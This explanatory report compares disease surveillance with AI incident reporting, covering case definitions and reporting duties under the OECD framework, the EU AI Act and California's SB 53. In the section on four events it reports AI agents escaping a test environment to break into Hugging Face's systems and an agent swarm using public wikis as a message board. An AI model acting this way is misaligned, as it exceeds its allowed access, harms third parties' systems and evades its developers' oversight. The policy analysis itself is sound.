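# Disease surveillance as a model for AI incident reporting and early warning

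## What disease surveillance does and why AI incident reporting is compared with it

Disease surveillance is the continuous collection and analysis of data about illness in a population so that health authorities can act on it. Governments use it to track how common a disease is, detect outbreaks and judge whether a control programme works. Much of it depends on legal requirements. Each US state, for example, has a list of notifiable diseases that doctors and laboratories must report to a health agency. AI incident reporting, which is much newer, is the collection of accounts of harm from artificial intelligence systems. Public databases that draw on the news have collected most of these accounts so far, but regulators have recently begun collecting them too under a few new laws. Since late 2025, several researchers have argued that AI incident reporting should learn from public health, though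 they do not all want to copy the same part of it.

### The surveillance cycle

Disease surveillance runs in a cycle. Someone detects an illness and reports it. The health agency verifies the report, analyses it alongside other reports, acts, and sends the results back to those who reported.

Suppose a caterer serves contaminated chicken at several weddings in one city. Some guests fall ill, and a few see doctors, who send specimens to a laboratory. The laboratory finds salmonella and reports it to the city's health agency. Epidemiologists there remove duplicate records, correct errors and confirm that each report describes a real infection. They call the patients to ask when their symptoms began and what they had eaten, and they compare the number of cases with the usual number for the season. Most of the patients they interview mention the same caterer. The agency closes the kitchen, warns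 local doctors and checks whether new cases stop.

The epidemiologist Jay Varma, who used to lead New York City's infectious disease programmes, describes the path from patient to laboratory to agency in Healthbeat's *How AI can make infectious disease surveillance smarter, faster, and more useful*. Many reports still arrive by fax or telephone, and a health department may learn that a laboratory has stopped reporting only when someone notices that it has sent nothing for a quarter. Wedding guests who stayed at home with a stomach ache are never counted, and agencies use the count knowing that it is incomplete.

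Other kinds of surveillance could also have detected the outbreak. In indicator-based surveillance, health agencies routinely collect structured reports, such as weekly counts of confirmed cases, and the outbreak would appear as a rise in salmonella cases. In event-based surveillance, they search unstructured sources, such as news, rumours and messages from clinicians, for signs of outbreaks. A local news story about wedding guests falling ill might reach the agency days before the laboratory results. In sentinel surveillance, agencies closely monitor a few selected sites, such as a dozen clinics that test every patient with a fever, to detect changes in the wider population.

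Agencies also differ in how actively they look for cases. In passive reporting, the agency waits for doctors, laboratories or companies to send reports. In active reporting, its staff seek out cases by calling laboratories or searching hospital records. Active reporting finds more cases but costs more per case.

Surveillance systems need different designs for different purposes. The Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, speaking at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Forecasting, Surveillance, and Early Warning* (2026), said that a system for detecting new threats does not need a representative picture of the population and works better if it oversamples the places where trouble is likely. A system for measuring how much disease there is does need a representative sample. An AI incident database built from news stories might therefore be tolerable for detecting new threats but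 useless for measuring how common incidents are.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet done so. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

Some events are hard to classify as incidents or near misses. In 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew a chatbot called Tessa after the chatbot reportedly gave people seeking help advice that could harm them. This was an incident if anyone followed the advice and got worse, and a near miss otherwise.

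Definitions of "incident" vary too. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, require harm directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as well as harm events, and reserve "hazard" for a condition of the system itself. To support including near misses, they cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and under 1% caused major harm. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, which nobody has established, a reporting system that records only harm would miss most of the events it could learn from.

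Public health researchers also look for hazards before anyone falls ill. At the same workshop, the ecologist Barbara Han described how her team predicts which bat species carry filoviruses, the family that includes Ebola virus, so that field researchers know where to sample. In 2018, researchers in Sierra Leone found a previously unknown Ebola virus in bats from species on the team's priority list. The closest practice in AI is the capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do, especially in dangerous fields.

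### Who has drawn the comparison

People who work with AI incident databases have borrowed most directly from disease surveillance. The two main databases are the AI Incident Database (AIID), which a non-profit edits from public submissions, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs by automated search of the news. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out that the number of recorded incidents can rise because AI systems have become more dangerous, because more people use them, or because journalists have taken an interest. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, start from the same problem. The practitioners they interviewed in government safety institutes, companies, universities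 and civil society wanted above all to know which harms are growing. Both teams turn to epidemiology because epidemiologists have long had to answer that question with poor data.

*Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* (March 2026) is about how hospitals should prepare for failures that recur across many sites because the sites share a vendor or a way of working. It gives a healthcare AI equivalent for each surveillance term. Performance dashboards and alerts tied to patient outcomes belong to the indicator-based layer, while clinicians' complaints, vendor notices and outside validation studies belong to the event-based one. Its argument is about preparedness, meaning testing before deployment, monitoring with set thresholds for escalation, and a plan for withdrawing a faulty system. The abstract states that this argument does not depend on AI failures being epidemics.

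Tempest-Walters (2025), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, would begin earlier, with routine use in which nothing has yet gone wrong. The journal *AI & Society* received the paper in November 2025 and accepted it in July 2026. It covers regulated work such as medicine, lending and law, where written policies exist and an accountable expert reviews what the AI system produces. Software would compress every exchange between expert and system into eight fields:

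- the task, the system's recommendation and the reasons it gave;
- the severity of the harm that would follow if the recommendation were wrong and someone acted on it;
- a score for whether the recommendation fits the applicable policy, and another for whether evidence supports the reasons;
- whether the expert contested the output, and what the expert used instead.

In the paper's hypothetical example, an AI system advises a lender to reject a mortgage application because the applicant has a short employment history. The advice fits the lender's policy, but researchers consider short employment a weak predictor of default once they account for income stability, so the evidence score is low. The loan officer objects, supplies more context and ends up with a conditional approval. From thousands of such records, the lender could see where its AI system repeatedly reasons badly without needing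 to understand the model's internal workings, just as John Snow traced cholera to contaminated water in the 1850s without knowing of the bacterium.

So far this is a plan with a small trial. A second language model assigns the scores, so Tempest-Walters concedes that the measuring instrument is the same class of system as the thing it measures, which has no parallel in epidemiology. In the trial, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored treatment plans that two older OpenAI models and a board of specialists had written for 19 fictional rheumatology patients. It scored every plan twice and gave the same policy score 84% of the time and the same evidence score 81% of the time. That is decent consistency, but it doesn't show that the scores are accurate. GPT-4 outscored the specialists on evidence, 2.11 to 1.95 on a three-point scale, largely because Gemini credited only what it could find in a single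 guideline. The trial did not test whether low scores predict harm, which is left to later stages of the research.

Despite its title, *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has little bearing on how to report AI incidents. It treats AI as a determinant of health and uses methods from environmental epidemiology to explore how to measure people's exposure to it.

### Three claims that can stand or fall separately

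"AI should learn from disease surveillance" can mean at least three things. The most modest version, which the two database papers argue for, is that analysts of AI incidents should adopt the statistical tools epidemiologists use to interpret incomplete counts. This requires nothing from companies or governments, and anyone with better data can check it. Abraham and colleagues ran such a check on self-driving cars and concluded that the statistics could inform a panel of experts but could not replace one.

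A stronger claim is that AI companies should have to report defined events to an authority, as laboratories report salmonella. This claim depends on whether the companies learn of the events and whether anyone notices when they fail to report them, not on how good the resulting statistics are.

The most ambitious claim concerns international institutions. The International Health Regulations (IHR) are binding rules that require states to report serious health events to the World Health Organization (WHO). Governments detect, assess and notify, WHO seeks verification, and a response follows. WHO's Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), the system's formal alarm. An AI equivalent would require states to report unwelcome information about their own companies. The healthcare paper uses the IHR sequence as a template for coordination, but it presents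 its institutions as design proposals and leaves their cost and legal basis for later work.

A method for distinguishing rising use from rising danger could work even if governments never notified each other of AI failures. Reporting duties don't have to be modeled on public health, and most of the people who have designed them for AI drew on other fields.

### The rival models

Aviation is the usual example. In the United States, pilots, controllers and mechanics can report unsafe events confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator cannot use the reports to punish the people who file them. The system has collected over two million reports since 1975. A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot impose them.

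Cybersecurity has moved from voluntary information sharing towards mandatory reporting. A 2022 US law sets deadlines for operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial attacks (72 hours) and ransom payments (24 hours). Drug and vaccine safety monitoring relies on reports of suspected harm after a product reaches the market. US law requires manufacturers to report, and healthcare providers must also report certain reactions to vaccines. Patients can report voluntarily.

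In March 2024, before any US state had a reporting law for frontier AI, Dixon and Frase studied incident reporting in healthcare, transport and cybersecurity for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They proposed a hybrid instead of choosing one sector's system. It would combine mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports and reports from citizens, all to a common standard, with an independent investigation board like those in transport. Their case against relying on voluntary reports draws heavily on hospital data. New York State's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system collected 176 from the same state over a similar period. The gap is too wide to dismiss, but it overstates the effect of making reports mandatory because the voluntary system was meant only for the gravest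 errors.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, reached a similar design by drawing on examples from vaccines, transport and cybersecurity. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues favour mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, starting with a tightly defined set of harms so that important reports are not lost among irrelevant ones. They note that passive reporting is cheap for the government, which mostly waits for reports to arrive, but that compliance can be low even where the law requires reports of adverse vaccine reactions. They think such systems work best on risks that companies and regulators both want to reduce. California and New York have since enacted incident-reporting laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose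 models.

Wei and Heim looked at nine US industries, from nuclear power to dams, and drew up a set of questions for designers of reporting systems. The questions are about whether the goal is learning or accountability, who reports and to whom, whether the system covers safety, rights or security, and whether it accepts reports of hazards and near misses or only of harm. They are also about whether reporting is compulsory, who learns the reporter's name, and whether the recipient then shares the information, publishes it, audits the company or punishes it.

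The goal of a reporting system limits its other design choices. A regulator that uses companies' reports to fine them will soon receive fewer voluntary reports. NASA is a good host for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) because it has no power over airlines. For this reason, Wei and Heim expect that AI may need several systems at once, with mandatory reporting for severe harm and voluntary reporting for the rest.

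They also doubt that the aviation model would work for AI. The US railway regulator copied ASRS, again with NASA as host, and only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. AI developers compete fiercely and guard information about their models. The labour unions that help to run other voluntary aviation schemes barely exist in the AI industry, and harm from a general-purpose model can occur in any sector. Wei and Heim's best example of reporting on such dispersed harm is pesticides, where farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, state governments and WHO all take part. Much of that network already belongs to the public health system, yet none of these three studies bases its proposal on notifiable disease.

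### What disease surveillance adds

Accident investigators usually start with a known event and ask why it happened, while epidemiologists often start with a case count they know is wrong and ask what it implies about the people who were never counted. In aviation, a raw count can be close to the true one. According to one estimate cited by Wei and Heim, the regulator receives reports of 91% of collisions between airliners and wildlife. Reporting of most AI harms is far less complete.

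Public health agencies have routines for making decisions when data are uncertain. Abraham and colleagues recount that case counts during the COVID-19 pandemic were too unstable for precise real-time estimates, so agencies classified the epidemic by phase and matched their measures to the phase. The researchers propose six phases for AI harms, ranging from no recorded occurrence, through rapid expansion, to rare and under control.

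Surveillance also covers whole populations, and some AI failures are visible only at that level. The healthcare paper describes a model that learned to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays at two hospital systems. On a common measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.931 on new images from those systems but 0.815 on images from a third. The score fell partly because the model had learned to recognise which hospital an image came from, and pneumonia was far more common at one of the original two than at the other (34.2% of images against 1.2%). Staff at either training site could have tested the model on their own patients and found little wrong, because the fault showed up only in comparisons across hospitals.

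AI failures can also spread, as diseases do, because the same system is copied to many sites. Researchers tested a sepsis warning model built into Epic's widely used hospital records software on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Its area under the curve, a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is chance, was 0.63, against the developer's reported 0.76 to 0.83. It caught a third of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Every hospital that switched it on was using the same design. Bommasani and colleagues note that a prompt that defeats one language model's safeguards often works on others. An agency that learns of such a failure at one site therefore has reason to check other sites immediately, as it would with an infection. Academic researchers, rather than a standing surveillance system, uncovered both hospital failures, so the cases show a need for cross-site monitoring but not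 how well it would work.

Drug safety shares more of this outlook than aviation does, because it too follows products through large populations. Public health also has the full series of steps from defining a case to raising an international alarm, several of which have only weak counterparts in AI.

| Part of disease surveillance | Nearest AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| Case definition | Definitions of "incident" from the OECD and in statutes, which differ |
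| Notifiable-disease laws | Incident-reporting duties in the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act |
| Laboratory confirmation | Review by database editors; no agreed method of technical investigation |
| Indicator-based surveillance | Mandatory collision reports from self-driving car tests in California; hospital performance dashboards |
| Event-based surveillance | AIID and AIM |
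| Sentinel surveillance | Nothing established; the recording scheme of Tempest-Walters, if selected institutions adopted it |
| Exposure (the denominator of a rate) | Miles driven, for self-driving cars; rarely public for other systems |
| Search for pathogens in animals | Capability evaluations |
| IHR notification and PHEIC | Calls for a global reporting system, without binding duties on states |

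## Deciding what counts as a case

To count cases of a disease, a health agency needs a case definition, which is a written set of criteria for what counts as a case. For an infectious disease, it usually combines clinical criteria (symptoms and signs), laboratory criteria (a test result) and epidemiological criteria (where, when and from whom the patient could have caught the infection). Doctors do not need the definition to treat anyone, so an ill patient who falls just outside it still gets treatment.

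The epidemiologists investigating the wedding caterer might sort cases by certainty. A suspected case would be a guest who had diarrhoea within three days of a wedding. A probable case would be a suspected case who had also eaten the chicken. A confirmed case would be a guest whose specimen contained salmonella. The labels don't measure how ill the guest was, so someone with a mild stomach ache can be a confirmed case, while someone who died before giving a specimen may only ever be a probable one. The agency can then close the kitchen based on suspected cases and publish a count of confirmed cases weeks later.

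### Sensitivity and specificity

A case definition's sensitivity is the share of true cases it captures, and its specificity is the share of non-cases it excludes. Tightening the definition usually raises specificity and lowers sensitivity.

Suppose 1,000 people attended the weddings and salmonella infected 100 of them. A broad definition, diarrhoea within three days, counts 90 of the 100 infected guests, so its sensitivity is 90%. It also counts 90 of the 900 uninfected guests, whose diarrhoea came from alcohol or another illness, so its specificity is also 90%. Half of the agency's 180 cases are therefore false. A narrow definition that requires a positive laboratory test counts only the 40 infected guests who gave a specimen.

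Now suppose the caterer cleans up its kitchen and only 10 of the next 1,000 guests catch salmonella.

| | 100 guests infected | 10 guests infected |
|---|---|---|
| Count under the broad definition | 180 (90 true) | 108 (9 true) |
| Count under the narrow definition | 40 (all true) | 4 (all true) |

Infections and the narrow count have both fallen by 90%, but the broad count has fallen by only 40% because almost everyone it now includes is a false positive. In general, the count equals sensitivity × true cases + (1 − specificity) × non-cases, so when true cases are rare, false positives outnumber them.

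A narrow definition is therefore usually better for following a trend, provided that the share of patients who get tested stays the same. If twice as many guests give specimens because of publicity, the confirmed count doubles even if there are no more infections. A broad definition is better in the first days of an outbreak, when missing a case does more harm than investigating a false one.

The same arithmetic applies to AI. People have an enormous number of conversations with chatbots, and few of those conversations end in serious harm, so a case definition loose enough to include every harmful conversation would mostly include harmless ones.

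### How a new definition changes the count

In 1993 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) widened its definition of AIDS. Until then, a person infected with HIV counted as an AIDS case only after developing one of a list of illnesses. The CDC added tuberculosis of the lungs, recurrent pneumonia and invasive cervical cancer to the list. It also began counting infected adults and adolescents who had fewer than 200 CD4 cells (the immune cells that HIV destroys) per microlitre of blood. Reported cases more than doubled that year, although the virus was not spreading twice as fast. Many of the people added would have been counted later, when they fell ill, so the change also moved cases from later years into 1993.

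China changed its definition of a COVID-19 case several times in early 2020. An early version required a link to Wuhan, the city where doctors first noticed the outbreak. Doctors elsewhere could not count patients without such a link, so the outbreak looked more confined to Wuhan than it was. In February the surrounding province, Hubei, began to count patients whom doctors had diagnosed from symptoms and chest scans without a positive laboratory test, which added many thousands of patients to its total in a single day. The authorities dropped this category later that month. Anyone who read the daily counts as new infections would have mistaken these changes in definition for a sharp rise and then a sharp fall in infections.

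When a case definition changes, agencies can make counts easier to compare over time by using both the old and new definitions for a while. Hubei listed its clinically diagnosed patients separately from the confirmed ones, so analysts could subtract them from the total.

### Does AI lack a natural case definition?

When Wei and Heim reviewed the field in July 2025, they found no consensus on what an AI "incident" was. Over a year later, Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, wrote that no standards exist for AI incidents, and that efforts at transparency will be unreliable until someone develops them. They evidently think standards are possible. A more pessimistic critic could argue that they are not, on three premises:

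1. The definition of a disease rests on a test for a pathogen.
2. No such test exists for harm from AI.
3. Without a test, nobody can compare counts from different places or years.

Health agencies can define and count cases of a disease before anyone knows its cause, as the CDC did with AIDS. In June 1981 it published a report on five young men in Los Angeles with a rare pneumonia. Researchers did not identify the virus until 1983 and 1984, and a blood test reached general use only in 1985. In the meantime, the CDC tracked AIDS with a 1982 definition that covered people who had a disease that pointed to a failing immune system and no known reason for the failure. Those counts helped epidemiologists work out that AIDS spread through sex and blood before the virus was identified.

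After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China told hospitals to report "pneumonia of unknown cause", a surveillance category for diseases that doctors could not identify. The criteria were a fever, signs of pneumonia on a scan, a normal or low white blood cell count, and no improvement after several days of antibiotics. Doctors in Wuhan used the category for some of the first COVID-19 patients in December 2019, before any laboratory had published the new virus's genome.

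The second premise is closer to the truth, though it holds for some AI harms more than for others. A server log can show that someone copied a model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, but no measurement can show that a chatbot drove someone to suicide. The difficulty arises because the main definitions of an AI incident include its cause. A laboratory can confirm salmonella without knowing who served the contaminated food, but an event is an AI incident only if AI helped cause it, so whoever reports it must first judge whether AI contributed.

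A diagnostic test does not guarantee comparable counts. Doctors had been able to test for HIV since 1985, but the AIDS counts for 1992 and 1993 were still not comparable. Counts are comparable when people apply the same criteria in the same way, with or without a test.

The objection is partly right. Once researchers had an HIV test, they could see that the 1982 AIDS definition had mainly missed people who were infected but not yet seriously ill. AI harms are too varied for any single test to reveal all the cases a definition misses, so nobody will be able to state the sensitivity of a definition of "AI incident". But health agencies define measles, salmonella infection and AIDS separately, and have no case definition of "illness". Separate definitions for, say, stolen weights and self-harm after chatbot use would be easier to write and check than a definition of AI harm in general. However,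 the main legal and official texts mostly define the general category.

### What the main texts say

The OECD's definition is the broadest. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) draws on more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and laws. It defines an AI incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of AI systems "directly or indirectly" leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights (including labour and intellectual property rights), property, communities or the environment. The definition of a hazard lists the same harms but requires only that the event "could plausibly lead" to them.

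The accompanying notes widen the definition further. Health includes mental health, use includes deliberate misuse, and harm to property includes financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation. Near misses count as hazards. Harm can also occur before release, as when a developer infringes copyright by training a model on protected work.

Perset and Aranda also define a serious incident, which involves death or another serious harm, and a disaster, which may exceed a community's capacity to cope. They leave each jurisdiction to decide what "serious" means. Their OECD scale measures how bad an event is, whereas classifying disease cases as suspected, probable or confirmed measures how sure the agency is that the event happened as described. An alleged death from an AI system and a proven one would sit at the same level of the OECD scale.

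*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) keeps the definitions of incident and hazard and builds a reporting form around them. The form has 29 items, seven of them mandatory, chosen from 88 candidates in four existing sources. An item qualified if it appeared in at least three of the sources or supplied an essential detail that the recurring items missed. The items include when the event happened, how severe the harm was, whom it affected and what the AI system was doing. If reporters in different countries filled in the same form, an analyst could apply one definition to all the reports afterwards, much as a reader of Hubei's figures could subtract the clinical diagnoses.

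In the EU AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a "serious incident" is an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
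- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act's definition of a serious incident is close to the OECD's, and draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) confirms that the two are meant to align. Some differences would still affect a count. The OECD requires a violation of rights to be serious, while the Act counts any infringement of the relevant obligations. The Act also leaves out harm to communities. Article 3 defines 68 terms but not "incident" on its own, so the definition of a serious incident depends partly on an undefined word.

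The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explains how developers can meet their duties under the Act. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) points out that the Code binds only the companies that sign it, which include OpenAI. The Code adopts the Act's definitions but adds a reportable outcome that the Act does not mention, a "serious cybersecurity breach", such as the theft of model weights or a cyberattack. It also states that harm to health can be mental. Signatories must report harm when they establish, or "suspect with reasonable likelihood", that their model led to it. Of the four texts, the Code comes closest to epidemiology's suspected and probable cases.

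California's SB 53 has the narrowest definition. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to, or modification or theft of, a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury";
- harm from the materialisation of a "catastrophic risk";
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
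- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

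Only the deception clause can apply when nobody has been harmed. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

### Four events under four definitions

The first event is the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. Some of the agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Hennis, OpenAI says it handled the breach as a traditional security incident. Matias and Zhang blame insufficient safeguards around the test. They add that AI developers soon identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

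The second event is a suicide linked to a chatbot. *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, The Future Society's account of an expert meeting in December 2025, mentions teenagers' suicides that people have linked to companion chatbots. The other two events are hypothetical. In one, a thief copies a frontier model's weights and nobody is hurt. In the other, a developer tests a model and finds a dangerous capability that nobody has used yet.

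The entries below are readings of the wording, not rulings by a regulator.

| Event | OECD | EU AI Act: "serious incident" | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53: "critical safety incident" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Incident | Arguable; depends on how serious the harm to property was | Yes, as a cyberattack, if the Code covers a model under test | Only if the deception clause applies |
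| Suicide linked to a chatbot | Serious incident, if the chatbot led to it even indirectly | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, even if the developer only suspects a link with reasonable likelihood | No, unless it followed from a loss of control |
| Theft of weights, no injury | Hazard; arguably an incident | Arguable | Yes; the Code gives this example | No |
| Test finds a dangerous capability, no harm | Hazard | No | No | No, unless the deception clause applies |

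The four texts never all agree on whether an event counts as a case. If thieves stole the weights of ten frontier models in one year without injuring anyone, and every developer complied with the reporting rules, Europe could record ten cases and California none.

The Hugging Face break-in is the hardest to classify. Hennis thinks it fits the Act's framework, but he doesn't test it against each outcome. Nobody is known to have died, so the closest match is serious harm to property, and the Act doesn't define how much harm is serious. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If the agents ran on an unreleased model, OpenAI could argue that the duties on general-purpose models did not yet apply. A definition with that gap would exclude some of the events that testing is most likely to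 produce.

In California, an autonomous cyberattack is one way a catastrophic risk can arise, but this one would have had to cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The remaining option is the deception clause, which requires both the use of "deceptive techniques" to get round a control and evidence that catastrophic risk had materially increased. The test was designed to elicit hacking, and a regulator might well decide that it was not designed to elicit deception of OpenAI. The agents got round a control by breaking out of the test environment, but it is less clear that they deceived anyone.

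For the suicide, causation matters more than the wording of the definitions. The OECD, the Act and the Code all include deaths that an AI system indirectly led to, but none explains how to decide whether it did. A developer that waits for proof may never report, but if it reports every user's death, many of those reports will be unrelated to its chatbot. The Code's threshold, "suspect with reasonable likelihood", allows a developer to report before the cause is known. An event can meet the Act's definition and still go unreported, because the Act's reporting duties cover only high-risk systems and the most capable general-purpose models.

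Stolen weights fit the OECD definition of an incident awkwardly because the AI system was stolen and did not itself cause the harm. The theft is more clearly a hazard, since whoever holds the weights could use them to do damage. Finding a dangerous capability is a hazard for the same reason, and both the Code and SB 53 handle such findings mainly through separate risk assessments.

SB 53 also limits cases to incidents with frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers may report incidents with smaller models but do not have to. Matias and Zhang object to such thresholds in discussing New York's RAISE Act. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. They would rather set the boundary by how autonomously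 a system acts, where people deploy it and what tools it can use. If such a worm ran on models below the threshold, it could do great damage without adding to California's case count. China's early requirement of a link to Wuhan had the same flaw because it excluded cases without that link, however serious they were.

Some events fall outside nearly every definition. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that a swarm of its agents had written to several public websites, including a dormant German-language wiki, and used them as a message board. Hennis compared this with the Act's four outcomes and found that only harm to property was arguable. OpenAI said that it needed to expand its disclosure practices and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intend. The wiki posts did little damage, but, as in the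 Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents had acted on someone else's systems in a way the company did not intend. An epidemiologist would want to record the posts for the same reason that a hospital records an unusual infection in a patient who recovers.

### Three disputes at the Athens Roundtable

The expert meeting of December 2025 was a closed session of the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and the law, held that year in London. The 36 experts who attended came from 12 countries and included staff of governments, AI companies and international bodies. The Future Society, which organised the conference, recorded three disagreements among them over what an AI incident is. The participants spoke anonymously and did not vote, so its account does not include how many took each side.

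Some definitions of an AI incident cover only proven harm, while others also include near misses and hazards. The OECD covers both under separate names. The AI Incident Database accepts any "alleged harm or near-harm event", including unverified claims, so that it can pick up weak signals early. California's SB 53 generally requires harm but makes an exception for deception. That exception is the only part of the definition that works as an early warning, but The Future Society's summary of the law omits it and lists only the three kinds of conduct behind a catastrophic risk.

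Participants also disputed whether to count deliberate misuse of a system that works as designed, as when a fraudster uses an AI tool to imitate someone's voice. The OECD explicitly includes misuse. Under the EU Act, the answer may depend on the meaning of "incident", which the Act does not define, because a system that does what its user asks has not malfunctioned. The distinction matters for prevention, since a developer can repair a malfunction but may need to restrict access to stop misuse. There is less reason to use it to exclude misuse from the count. Public health agencies count both deliberate and accidental poisonings, and record the intent separately.

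The last dispute was over harms not caused by a single event. Some participants considered rapid job losses from automation a reportable harm, perhaps even a crisis, while others saw them as the normal effect of a working technology. The OECD's phrase "series of events" allows many small incidents to add up to a serious one, but SB 53 requires a "single incident" for a catastrophic risk. The EU Act has a separate category, "widespread infringement", for unlawful conduct that harms people's collective interests across several member states. Providers of high-risk systems must report these infringements as well as serious incidents, according to European Commission guidance.

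The Future Society describes the result as a "moving boundary". Depending on the definition, a reporting duty can miss early warnings or bury them in noise. The organisation recommends broad definitions of harm, with mandatory reports for severe incidents and voluntary channels for near misses. That would ease the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity, because a regulator could calculate trends from the mandatory reports alone. It would not settle the dispute over job losses. Epidemiologists face a similar problem with air pollution, which shortens many lives but rarely appears as the cause of a particular death. They estimate its toll by comparing death rates in more and less polluted places, which doesn't require a case definition for individual deaths. Labour economists could study automation in much the same way.

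## Legal duties to report

A case definition has no effect until someone has a duty to apply it. Public health law gives that duty to doctors and laboratories, while the new AI laws give it mainly to the companies that build AI systems. To show the difference, this section follows one wedding guest with salmonella, first in the United States and then in England.

### One case in two countries

When a laboratory in the United States finds salmonella in a patient's specimen, state law requires both the laboratory and the patient's doctor to tell the local or state health department. The deadline depends on the state and the disease. *Completeness of Communicable Disease Reporting, North Carolina, USA, 1995–1997 and 2000–2006* (Sickbert-Bennett, Weber and colleagues, 2011) describes North Carolina's rules, which required doctors to report some diseases immediately, some within 24 hours and others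 within seven days. The report includes the patient's name so that health department staff can call them.

The department then removes the guest's name and sends the record to the CDC. CDC's *How We Conduct Case Surveillance* calls the first step "case reporting", which is mandatory, and the second "case notification", which is voluntary. No federal law requires states to tell the CDC about a salmonella case, but they take part anyway. According to CDC's *What is Case Surveillance?*, about 3,000 health departments send data to 60 state, territorial and other departments, which pass on nearly 2.7 million cases a year.

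The CDC and an association of state epidemiologists agree on a national list of about 120 notifiable conditions, but each state decides what its doctors must report, so the national data have gaps. CDC's *National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System (NNDSS)* explains that some states do not require reports of coccidioidomycosis, a fungal infection, and therefore send the CDC none.

Doctors in England must report suspected food poisoning, a notifiable disease, without waiting for laboratory confirmation, according to the UK Health Security Agency's *Notifiable diseases and how to report them*. They have three days to file an online report. If the case is urgent, they must also telephone within 24 hours. Food poisoning is urgent when it is part of a cluster, such as several guests falling ill after a wedding.

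Formally, the doctor notifies the "proper officer" of the local authority, who is usually a member of a UKHSA regional team. Under *The Health Protection (Notification) Regulations 2010*, the officer has three days to inform UKHSA, and must also inform the authority where the guest lives if it is a different one. The laboratory has a separate duty to notify UKHSA within seven days of identifying salmonella. If its report lacks the guest's address, UKHSA can ask whoever ordered the test, who then has three days to supply it. A laboratory that fails to report without a reasonable excuse commits an offence and can be fined, but the regulations on doctors' notifications include no penalty.

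Doctors in England must also report an infection that is not on the list if they think it could significantly harm human health. This rule matters because lists go out of date. In April 2025 the government added eight diseases to the doctors' list and ten organisms to the laboratories' list (UKHSA, *Changes to health protection notification regulations (NOIDs)*, 2025). Until then, a doctor who suspected Middle East respiratory syndrome, a coronavirus infection first identified in 2012, would have had to rely on this rule to report it.

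UKHSA publishes weekly counts of the notifications laboratories send it. Its *NOIDs causative agents* (2026) lists 383 salmonella notifications for the week ending 15 August 2026, 309 of which do not specify the type. Five weeks earlier, only 61 of 347 lacked a type. Between those two weeks, notifications of one common type, *Salmonella enteritidis*, fell from 107 to 37. This fall most likely reflects the time typing takes rather than a decline in infections. UKHSA warns that it has not yet applied a case definition to these test results, so they are not counts of cases.

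UKHSA paused its weekly figures on doctors' notifications in April 2025, partly because the figures were less complete than what doctors had reported to its local teams. Those teams continued to act on the notifications (UKHSA, *Notifiable diseases*, 2025). A reporting duty can therefore help to stop an outbreak even when the public statistics are poor or missing.

### Two reporters for one case

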